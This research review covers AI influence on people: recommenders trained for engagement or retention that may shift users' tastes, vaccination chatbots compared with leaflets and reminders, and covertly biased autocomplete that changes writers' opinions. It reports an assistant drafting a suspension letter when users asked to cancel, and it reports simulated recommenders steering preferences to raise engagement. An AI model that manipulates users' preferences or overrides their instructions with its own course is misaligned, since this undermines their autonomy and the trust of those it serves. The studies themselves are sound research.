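Before releasing a new recommender, a company might want to know whether it will change users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast this from records of what past users saw and chose. The method trains a neural network on these records to estimate a user's current preferences from their history, and assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices. It then uses the network and the rule to simulate a user choosing from the new recommender's lists. After each choice, it updates the history and estimates the preferences again, which gives a forecast of how they would change over time.

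The company then has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few *safe shifts* and penalize departures from them, which avoids having to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalty depends on how much a user with these safe preferences would have valued the items the recommender showed. In the example above, a user whose tastes had stayed the same would have clicked on only 3 of the 10 showings of topic B instead of 6.5, and the difference of 3.5 would make the policy suspect.

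They tested the idea on simulated users and scored each recommender's choices by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | By the user's actual preferences | By their initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

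The first column measures engagement, which was 31% higher with the long-horizon recommender than with the myopic one. But users with their original tastes would have got nothing from the long-horizon recommender's choices. Adding the penalty fixed this and cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. The high scores in the other two columns are less impressive than they look, because the penalized recommenders were trained on those same scores.

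The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting that would reward manipulation. Their simulated users behaved more predictably once they had certain tastes, so shifting them towards those tastes raised engagement. Nobody had yet measured how often real recommenders change people in undesirable ways.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the problem beyond recommenders to AI systems that can change the values by which a person judges them. The same event may then be good by the person's old values and bad by their new ones. Existing methods of training AI to satisfy people may also systematically reward it for influencing them in questionable ways.

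### Compulsive use without planning

A recommender can also affect habits, which may conflict with what people prefer on reflection. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who learn at the same time as the recommender. Each user combines habit, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, with planning, which considers later consequences. In the simulation, a short visit to social media can turn into a long one, and long visits have harmful after-effects.

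The recommender received +1 when a user accepted a recommendation and −1 when they rejected it. Few users settled into moderate use. Most ended up choosing quick rewards over their long-term interests when most of the content was highly addictive, and gradually left the platform when most of it was not.

The researchers then added a second module with roughly the opposite goal. It gained a point when users avoided content and lost one when they stayed too long. This reduced compulsive use, but many users eventually stopped visiting, which no platform could accept. When both modules learned from every interaction, moderate use became more stable.

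Neither module plans ahead. Each keeps a running average of what has worked recently, so the compulsive behaviour came from a short-sighted recommender and users with strong habits. A short horizon doesn't protect people, even though a long one gives a recommender an incentive to change them. As in the other simulations, the users are simple and synthetic, and "addicted" describes a pattern of choices, not a diagnosis.

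### People who want to change

Keeping people's tastes as they were, or as random videos would have made them, is an odd goal, because many people would be glad if an app taught them to enjoy opera. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that penalties for preference change ignore whether people would consent to the change.

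A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also care how their preferences change, and generally prefer changes they chose to changes somebody else arranged. The same rise in clicks on a topic could therefore be education for one user and manipulation for another. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis can't distinguish the two without information about what the user wants.

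Clicks also don't reveal whether people are happy with their habits. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a person who falls for celebrity clickbait but would rather be someone who ignores it. Their clicks look just like those of a person who is happy with the habit. The paper argues that a recommender could hardly avoid asking its users what they want from it, and that it should also explain why they see what they see.

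Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users before the change happens, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. To do this, a recommender would have to predict how an item would affect each user, a forecast that Carroll and colleagues could check only in simulation. A less demanding option is to show people what the software has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

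*Compass* (2026) is one such design. While people scroll through videos, short prompts invite them to reflect on what they want to see. The system collects their answers on a page they can edit. It keeps adjusting the feed towards those answers because ordinary clicks can gradually pull it away.

But asking people what they want can influence their answers. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people often form their preferences while being questioned. It recommends giving them examples and contrasts to react to, which makes the questions easier to answer but gives whoever picks the examples some influence over the result. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and then respect the new ones.

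Another approach, proposed in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), is to judge a series of changes by the preferences the person has at the end. This would catch changes that people regret, but a system that left them content with anything would pass. Requiring approval both before and after the changes would largely fix this, but would also rule out good surprises that nobody would have requested.

All these remedies require the system to communicate with the user about what it is doing. A settings page might be enough for the simplest version. If the system asks the user questions and responds to the answers, the recommender gains part of the agentive interface it lacked.

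### How far platforms train for retention

*Retention* is the share of users who return after a given time. Several large platforms now use it to train their recommenders, though most rely on earlier signals that predict it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube of a recommender that maximized a user's total engagement over a period of days. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube has since deployed a system that combines short-term predictions into a list optimized for long-term satisfaction.

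The most direct case is Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes software trained to minimize the time between a user leaving the app and reopening it, summed over future visits with a discount factor of 0.95. For each request, the software sets eight weights for how much predicted watch time, likes, follows and other responses count toward a video's score. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores. After 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often than with the earlier method, and the app had 0.2% more daily users. Kuaishou adopted the system fully.

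Kuaishou, whose app now has more than 400 million daily users, still tracks retention closely. *SWIM* (2026), which tests a new way to choose among candidate lists, uses time in the app and seven-day retention as its main measures in live tests.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, defines the ideal objective as a discounted sum of users' future return visits. Because these visits are rare, come late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation, the method instead rewards actions that tend to precede them, such as saving images later in the same session. It also penalizes images that people open and abandon almost at once. Pinterest uses this approach in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

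*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Netflix, where the ranker is based on a language model. Separate models estimate how strongly each kind of viewing is linked to members' returning, exploring the catalogue and staying engaged, and examples with higher estimated value count for more in training. Full reinforcement learning did better in early trials but cost too much. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the ranker improved the company's main measure by 0.006%, a tiny but statistically significant gain.

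Recommenders that use reinforcement learning don't always optimize for the long term. *RecoMind* (2025) used reinforcement learning to increase satisfaction within a single session on a video platform, and the number of watches rose by 8.85%. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) predicts on how many of the next 60 days a listener will return to an item, but it reports that companies still commonly train on the chance of brief engagement. Companies choose which systems to write about, so outsiders can't tell what share of recommenders are trained for retention.

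The deployed systems also have less room for manipulation than the simulated ones. Kuaishou's policy adjusts eight general weights and can't schedule a week of right-wing articles for a left-wing user. Pinterest's rewards for deeper engagement stop at the end of the session, so the system isn't directly rewarded for changing a user's taste in a way that increases engagement a month later.

Another of Pinterest's rewards comes closer to topic B. Engineers had observed that people who find new uses for the site are more likely to stay, so in a live test they doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with content unlike their established interests. The share of weekly users with at least two kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Pinterest was deliberately training a recommender to widen what people want from it. Someone who came for recipes and discovered garden design may welcome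 this, but Pinterest's measures don't include whether users wanted their interests to grow.

Training for the long term can also help users. If people return because a service is useful, retention is a better goal than the next click. Pinterest's first penalty for images that users quickly abandoned improved the overall figures for its home feed, but when the company measured for longer, it found that less committed users were becoming less active. Its engineers changed the penalty for that group, and people then hid and reported fewer images.

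### Evidence of steering outside simulation

No published study has shown a deployed recommender learning to change people's tastes because the change brings more engagement later. The closest field evidence comes from a short-video platform's attempt to reduce late-night use, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep, and randomly chose which users would get them. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase continued for weeks after the campaign ended.

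Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing too few celebrity videos to people who would have liked them. The campaign forced it to show them some, and it learned from their responses to offer more. In effect, the platform's staff imposed the first showings of topic B, and the recommender learned from the results that B was worth showing.

That is a real case of a recommender working against its owner's stated aim, but Luo and colleagues interpret it as the recommender discovering an existing taste rather than creating a new one. The two are hard to tell apart from click records. If a user's clicks on a topic rise from 30% to 80%, the user may have come to like the topic, or the recommender may have found videos on it that they would have liked all along.

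Kuaishou's results are ambiguous in the same way. The difference in how often people opened the app grew for 100 days. Cai and colleagues attribute this growth to the software's continued training, but people gradually forming a habit would produce a similar curve.

Outside researchers can seldom settle this question. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that studies of real users are limited by short observation periods and platform restrictions, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) still describes simulation as the main method for studying long-term feedback when live experiments aren't feasible.

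A platform could run a better test by randomly giving some users a long-horizon recommender and others a myopic one for several months, then showing both groups the same random selection of items. If the two groups chose differently, the recommenders had changed their tastes differently. If the long-horizon group had moved towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, that would be good evidence of steering. Pinterest and Kuaishou already assign users to different recommenders when they test a new objective.

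Until somebody does the second half, it remains uncertain whether a retention-trained recommender keeps people mainly by serving them better, by changing them, or by some mixture of the two. Its training goal is clear, however. Kuaishou's feed shows six videos without addressing anyone, and it is trained on how soon the viewer comes back. Gwern's term "secret agent" fits it better than it fits Google Maps. The lack of an agentive interface is therefore no evidence that a system lacks a goal, and it makes the goal harder to notice. People can read a chatbot's sales pitch, but a viewer who suspects a feed can examine only the order of the videos.

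## Promoting vaccination by leaflet and by chatbot

Some decisions seem to call for answers to questions, which a feed cannot give. A parent who hesitates over a vaccine may fear side effects, think the child is too young or want more information, and an adviser could patiently respond to whichever concern matters most. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, is a good test of whether such an adviser helps. The vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-related cancers, but coverage among American adolescents has stalled at around 60%.

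Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had a child who was unvaccinated or whose status the parent didn't know. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. They also rated their reasons for not vaccinating, and side effects scored highest. About a week later, the researchers divided them at random into four groups:

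- A control group received no message.
- A leaflet group read 589 to 680 words of information from their country's health agency.
- One chatbot group talked with GPT-4o in its default style, which often used paragraphs and bullet points.
- Another chatbot group talked with GPT-4o in a conversational style, limited to three sentences per message.

The researchers instructed both chatbots to encourage vaccination and provided them with each parent's main reason for hesitating. Parents spent at least three minutes reading or chatting.

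### What the chatbots added to the leaflet

The table shows how much each treatment raised parents' stated chance of vaccinating compared with no message, in points on the 100-point scale. An asterisk marks an effect that could be due to chance.

| Group | Answered straight afterwards | Effect straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 90% | – | – | – |
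| Leaflet | 87% | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Default chatbot | 81% | 12.1 | 3.3* | 3.7* |
| Conversational chatbot | 81% | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0* |

Sehgal and colleagues also report these effects as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation was about 25 points after adjusting for parents' starting intentions. The immediate effects were 0.53 for the leaflet, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. A d of 0.53 puts the average parent in the leaflet group above roughly 70% of comparable parents who received no message.

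The leaflet and the default chatbot did not differ significantly, but the conversational chatbot did significantly worse than the leaflet. Compared with the default chatbot, the conversational one wrote far less (an average of 373 words versus 821) and had about 31% less effect, though their margins of error overlap. Researchers found a similar loss when they shortened an AI's replies in political conversations. The leaflet came from a health agency, so it differed from the chats in source as well as format, and that may have helped it.

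Parents found the default chatbot more empathetic than the leaflet and spent 69 seconds longer with it, but it was no more effective. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in a four-week study of exercise messages with 54 people, mostly young adults. Participants described their situation each day and received either a fixed template or a message written by a language model. In one version, an algorithm learned from ratings which templates to choose, much as a recommender would. People rated the language model's messages as substantially more helpful, apparently because the messages acknowledged what they had just written. These ratings don't show whether anyone exercised more.

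After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a statistically significant effect (d = 0.17). The default chatbot's effect narrowly missed significance, and neither chatbot differed significantly from the leaflet. The trial provides no evidence that conversation makes an effect last longer, but it doesn't establish that a leaflet's effect lasts longer either.

Parents assigned to a chatbot were also more likely to drop out. The odds that a parent answered straight afterwards were about half as high in each chatbot group as in the group with no message. Of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot, 72 opened the survey but left before answering the main question, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned to the leaflet. Those who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, which is reasonable only if the parents who left would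 have answered like similar parents who stayed.

The researchers had paid these parents to take part. In the hospital trial reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients could use a free chatbot before their appointments but did so for only 17.1% of visits. An agent that requires people to interact with it can fail to reach some who would read a leaflet.

Three minutes with GPT-4o is a modest test of what a chatbot can do. Newer models have been more persuasive on political issues, and a parent who seeks out a chatbot's advice might talk to it for longer. Sehgal and colleagues cite an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot beat an official brochure. However, parents spent much more time with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers measured intentions in the same session.

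### Chatbots connected to a health service

No treatment in the HPV trial detectably raised vaccination. By day 45, only 82 parents across the four groups reported that their child had received the vaccine, so the trial could have detected only a large effect. For the default chatbot, the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall in the odds of vaccination to a tripling. Forty-five days is also a short time to arrange an appointment, and parents may have misreported whether their child was vaccinated.

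*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the reverse from a trial in Chinese schools. Parents of girls in 90 classes were given a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks, while parents in another 90 classes received the usual health promotion. The chatbot answered from a checked database that covered clinic locations and appointments as well as the vaccine. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents booked or obtained a vaccination, compared with 1.8% in the other group, but parents' willingness to vaccinate changed no more with the chatbot than without it.

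The typical parent opened the chatbot once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, so longer conversations don't explain why this trial affected behaviour. Reminders and professional advice are possible explanations. Coordinators sent parents the chatbot link every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have raised interest by themselves. Nearly half the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the other group. Most of the measured gain was in bookings rather than vaccinations, because the preferred vaccine was scarce. Only 1.3% of daughters in the chatbot group had received a dose, against 0.1% in the other group.

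Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with two Hong Kong trials of chatbots built into health services. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 374 people aged 65 or over received monthly messages about a free vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which can cause pneumonia. One group's chatbot asked whether they intended to get vaccinated and sent a video suited to their answer. Those who were ready instead received the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals and were asked to state when and where they would go. The chatbot could also answer questions immediately by matching keywords to a database. The other group's chatbot only sent a standard video and passed questions to staff. In the tailored group, 29.4% got vaccinated and supplied a receipt as proof, compared with 18.7% in the other group.

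Both groups used a chatbot, so having one can't explain the difference. Instant answers probably can't explain all of it either, because only 70 of the 187 people in the tailored group asked a question. That group had 20 more vaccinations than the comparison group, and to account for this alone, the answers would have had to raise vaccination among the askers by about 29 percentage points. Tailored videos and concrete plans probably contributed, but the trial did not test them separately. A larger share of people completed at least one session with the tailored chatbot (79.7%) than with the standard one (57.8%), so interaction doesn't always drive people away.

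The other Hong Kong trial, *Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), offered free home testing kits to 531 men who have sex with men. A chatbot guided one group through the test and counselled them, while trained staff did the same for the other group by live chat or video call. Over six months, 81.2% of the chatbot group tested themselves, compared with 85.7% of the group with human support. The difference was within the trial's preset limit for equivalence.

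That result shows that a chatbot can replace a counsellor, but not that the dialogue led men to test themselves. Everyone could have a kit delivered, and only 15.6% of the men had used a self-test in the six months before the trial. In an earlier trial that the researchers cite, 87.9% of men offered the same staffed service tested themselves, compared with 2.3% of those who received general promotion of HIV testing. The service provided both free kits and counselling, but it is hard to test at home without a kit. The chatbot's clearest advantage was availability. Among the men who tested themselves, 91.2% of its users received counselling, compared with 62.6% of those who had to make an appointment with staff.

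*A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial, which compared a WhatsApp chatbot with a single one-way message among 249,705 adults in Chaco province who were due another dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The chatbot told people whether they were eligible, found nearby clinics, asked them to choose a date, reminded them the day before and gave directions. People answered by picking from menus, and no AI composed the replies. According to official records, the chatbot raised vaccination within four weeks by 1.56 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for the message.

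Brown and colleagues can't say which feature worked. About 25% of recipients went past the opening message, and only 3,705 of the 83,235 assigned to the chatbot completed every step. The trial excluded anyone who had never had a first dose, so most participants needed help with arrangements more than persuasion. These findings and the Hong Kong results suggest but don't prove that practical help did more than conversation. A better test would give some people a leaflet and others a chatbot, and randomly offer half of each group a booking.

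### Reminders and reserved appointments

Health services can also prompt action without a chatbot. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) tested text reminders to patients of an American health system. A reminder sent one day after patients learned they were eligible raised appointments by 6.07 percentage points and vaccinations by 3.57, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A reminder sent after eight days had less effect. *Nationwide demonstration of improved COVID-19 vaccination uptake through behavioural reminders* (Behrendt, Tagliaferri and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials in England, with about four million adults, in which better wording in eligibility texts raised uptake.

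A reserved appointment goes further, because it is booked before the person asks for one. *Nudging COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake by Changing the Default* (2022) reports an Italian trial in which 2,000 adults received either an appointment or an invitation to make one. *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?* gives the vaccination rates as 13.1% for those given an appointment and 9.9% for those invited to make one, but warns that Italians were relatively open to this approach. In Sweden, where uptake was already about 92%, *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination appointment letters on uptake by sociodemographic characteristics* found a gain of nearly 2 percentage points.

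Moeller, Halla and Thomas (2026), in *Pre-Booked Vaccination Appointments as a Nudge*, studied a harder case, that of Austrian adults who were still unvaccinated in late 2021 although many centres took people without an appointment. Letters with a reserved time and place raised the vaccination rate on the appointment day by 0.8 percentage points. The effect was much weaker in areas with more support for a party founded to oppose COVID-19 vaccination. Moeller and colleagues conclude that such letters help people who face practical obstacles but do little for those with firm objections.

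| What people received | Compared with | Extra people vaccinated per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored chatbot, Hong Kong | Chatbot with a standard video | 10.7 |
| Text one day after notice of eligibility, United States | No reminder | 3.6 |
| Reserved appointment, Italy | Invitation to book | 3.2 |
| Reserved appointment, Sweden | People just outside the age cut-off | 2.0 |
| Menu chatbot, Argentina | No message | 1.6 |
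| HPV chatbot, China | Usual health promotion | 1.2 |
| Text eight days after notice of eligibility, United States | No reminder | 1.1 |
| Reserved appointment, Austria | No reserved appointment | 0.8 |
| One-way message, Argentina | No message | 0.6 |

These figures cover different vaccines and periods, from a single day in Austria to more than a year in Hong Kong, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Circumstances also matter a great deal. In Argentina, where demand had fallen, the chatbot had less than three times the effect of the one-way message, while the early American text had about six times the effect of that same message. Health services should therefore compare a chatbot with a good reminder in the same place and at the same time, as Brown and colleagues did.

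### Intentions, actions and delegated action

People's stated reactions to a method can be a poor guide to its effect on their behaviour. *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support*, a survey experiment in the G7 countries, found that automatic enrolment for a booster slightly reduced people's stated intention to get one, by 0.065 points on a six-point scale. Yet reserved appointments raised actual vaccination in Italy, Sweden and Austria. Conversation, by contrast, can appeal to people without changing what they do. The review *Nudging toward vaccination* describes a trial in 30 American clinics in which HPV vaccination rose when staff said the child was due for the vaccine, but not when they opened a discussion about it.

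Of these methods, the reserved appointment comes closest to acting on a person's behalf, and it has no persona or dialogue. A letter may be enough where a health service knows who is due a vaccine and can assign times. An AI agent could matter more where the booking depends on facts the service lacks, such as which afternoon a parent has free, or where a willing person must get through several websites and forms. An agent could also book the appointment before the person's intention fades. The leaflet's effect on parents fell by more than half within 15 days, and a booking made in the first few minutes might have preserved some of it. A link alone seems too weak, because nobody in the leaflet group clicked the scheduling link that the researchers offered American parents. The AI did not book the appointment in any of the chatbot trials, so the effect of having it do so remains untested.

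An AI agent acting for someone can also change the outcome without first changing that person's mind. In a 360-person experiment reported in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), an AI assistant sometimes drafted a letter suspending an arrangement when the user had asked to cancel it. Of the people who received this letter instead, 75.0% sent it, including 11 who still said they wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent followed their instructions.

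Sending a finished letter takes almost no effort, but people with a reserved vaccination appointment still have to go to the clinic. In Italy, only about one in eight people who were given an appointment got vaccinated. Acting on people's behalf probably influences them most when it leaves them little to do except accept.

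## Shaping opinions through writing suggestions

Email programs, phones and word processors now suggest the next few words as a person types. The person can accept them or keep typing. If the suggestions favor one side of an argument, they may change what people write, and perhaps also what they think.

Autocomplete is a recommender that has no persona and does not act on the writer's behalf. Like a chatbot, it composes each suggestion in response to what the writer has just typed, but it continues the writer's own sentence in the first person instead of addressing the writer.

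### Writing about social media with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3 writing assistant whose suggestions favoured social media in one group and criticized it in the other. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion of up to two sentences began to appear letter by letter.

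The bias came from two short instructions that participants never saw. The researchers put one before the writer's text to tell the model which side to argue. They inserted the other just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to agree with writers who took the opposing side. Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

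People using the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Paid participants might have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, and this explains part of the result. The assistant's effect on the text was about half as large among people who spent four to six minutes writing as among those who took less than 160 seconds. The slower writers were still clearly affected, however, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

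In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Each shift was a little over half the size of the one produced by an open conversation in the experiment on basic income, and about six times the size of the one produced by covert remarks in that experiment. People using the writing assistant were already writing about social media, whereas the covert assistant had to wait for basic income to come up.

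Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose view matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. About 20% of the latter group thought it had influenced their argument. This grouping is approximate because the researchers asked participants about their original opinion only after they had finished writing.

### Suggestions compared with a list of arguments

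The 2023 experiment covered a single topic and could not show whether reading the same arguments would have changed people's minds just as much. Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers addressed both limitations in a study published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

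In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Others received no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had neither. Compared with the control group, the suggestions moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. This shift was somewhat larger than the one the chatbot produced on a five-point index in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, although people may hold firmer views on immigration than on school tests.

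This counts against the idea that a static message can do everything a responsive system can. However, people saw the list only once, before writing, and could skim it, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and fitted the sentence they were working on. A stricter test would show the same arguments beside the text at the same moments, but without a key for inserting them.

About 30% of people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. They are not a random group, because they chose to refuse the suggestions. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that also happened here, those who accepted none were probably more sceptical of testing to begin with, which would make their shift look smaller than it was.

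The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view," and the assistant, by then using GPT-4, suggested text saying that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who received suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not move. The effect therefore extends to at least some long-running political disputes.

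Warning participants about the bias, some before they wrote and others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

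### How suggestions steer a writer

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for an explanation in the writing process. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed each person while replaying their session on screen. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They conclude that autocomplete changes writing in three steps.

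The first is that suggestions capture attention. Writers usually pause to search their memory for something to say, but pausing also triggers a suggestion. One interviewee complained of no longer thinking about the text: "I'm reading the sentence." In the logs, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues calculated that this would have been only 72 seconds if people had paused as unaided writers did, so they apparently spent much of the time they saved reading and judging suggestions.

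Next, writers decide whether to include the suggestion, mainly based on whether they agree with it. Suggestions can meet this standard fairly easily. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Fake news and harassment are real problems, so the interviewee had no reason to reject a sentence about them.

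The assistant influences writers by choosing which ideas they get to judge. Suppose someone would agree with ten points in favour of social media and ten against it. An assistant that suggests only the ten criticisms can help them write a thoroughly critical essay in which they believe every sentence. Bhat and colleagues compare this to newspapers' power to decide which issues the public thinks about.

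Finally, writers make the idea their own by rewording it or adding an example from their lives. In the logs, each suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about that topic in the finished essay, and the writer had typed about two of them. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic. Two interviewees, for example, wrote counterarguments to ideas they disliked. That may help explain how suggestions influence people who accept none of them, although arguing against an idea seems unlikely to persuade someone of it.

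The logs provide good evidence that the assistants changed what people wrote about. The assistants were assigned at random, and the critical one led people to write more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The word counts are weaker evidence, because the software bases its suggestions on the text so far. Someone who starts writing about addiction will get more suggestions about addiction, even if the assistant didn't prompt the topic. The interviews record what people remembered thinking, and all 19 interviewees had used the assistant, so there is no comparison with unaided writing. Neither part of the study tests whether the change of topics caused the change of opinion, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

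Writing can also change opinions without any AI. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays. Those who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote a neutral essay. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, especially when they acted freely. But how much choice people had over the essay made no significant difference to their attitudes.

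It is unclear whether the freedom to refuse suggestions makes them more persuasive. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might change their opinions to match what they had written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. The autocomplete experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Persuasion without a speaker

Shoppers who distrust a sales chatbot can discount what it tells them, and readers of a leaflet can check who published it. But with autocomplete, the writer makes the argument, and the finished text doesn't show which ideas began as suggestions. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, and one denied being influenced because they had turned some down. That person could decide which suggestions to use but had no control over which ones appeared.

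People don't seem much less likely to notice bias in autocomplete than in a chatbot. When Salvi and colleagues tested a book chat that openly tried to persuade people, only about a fifth of them reported any bias. But warnings may help more against chatbots. A general warning gave people some protection against a political chatbot, while explicit warnings about biased autocomplete gave none. Perhaps people can discount a claim when they know who made it, but find it harder to discount sentences they have just written themselves. Nobody appears to have tested the same warning on both kinds of system.

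The influence can also spread to readers, who see only the writer's name. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three ordinary assistants that were not told to take a side. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An assistant then wrote its own version from the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

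Readers who knew nothing about the AI rated the writers of the assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up, telling writers that AI tends to have this effect did not make them more likely to edit the text or choose their own. In another experiment, the AI's paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human paragraphs did. The AI supplied whole paragraphs rather than short completions, and the ratings measured how writers came across, which may differ from what they came to believe.

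### Weaker bias, shorter suggestions and longer periods

Jakesch and colleagues designed their assistants to be much more one-sided than most real products probably are. The ordinary assistants that Röttger and colleagues tested exaggerated opinions people already held, rather than pushing everyone towards the same side.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it most. The two results are compatible, because the assistants in Röttger's study always received the writer's position, while a person who asks a chatbot for an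 essay may never state one.

Strong expectations also limit what suggestions can do. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people wrote short stories on their phones, most with single-word suggestions like those of an ordinary phone keyboard. Some suggestions went against gender stereotypes, for example by making a president a woman. In some scenarios these suggestions led to significantly more stories that went against the stereotype, but people overrode them much more often than stereotypical suggestions. Stories that fitted the stereotype remained more common in every scenario, even when all the suggestions went against it. Single words leave less room for an argument than the 24-word phrases in Williams-Ceci's study, and Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence.

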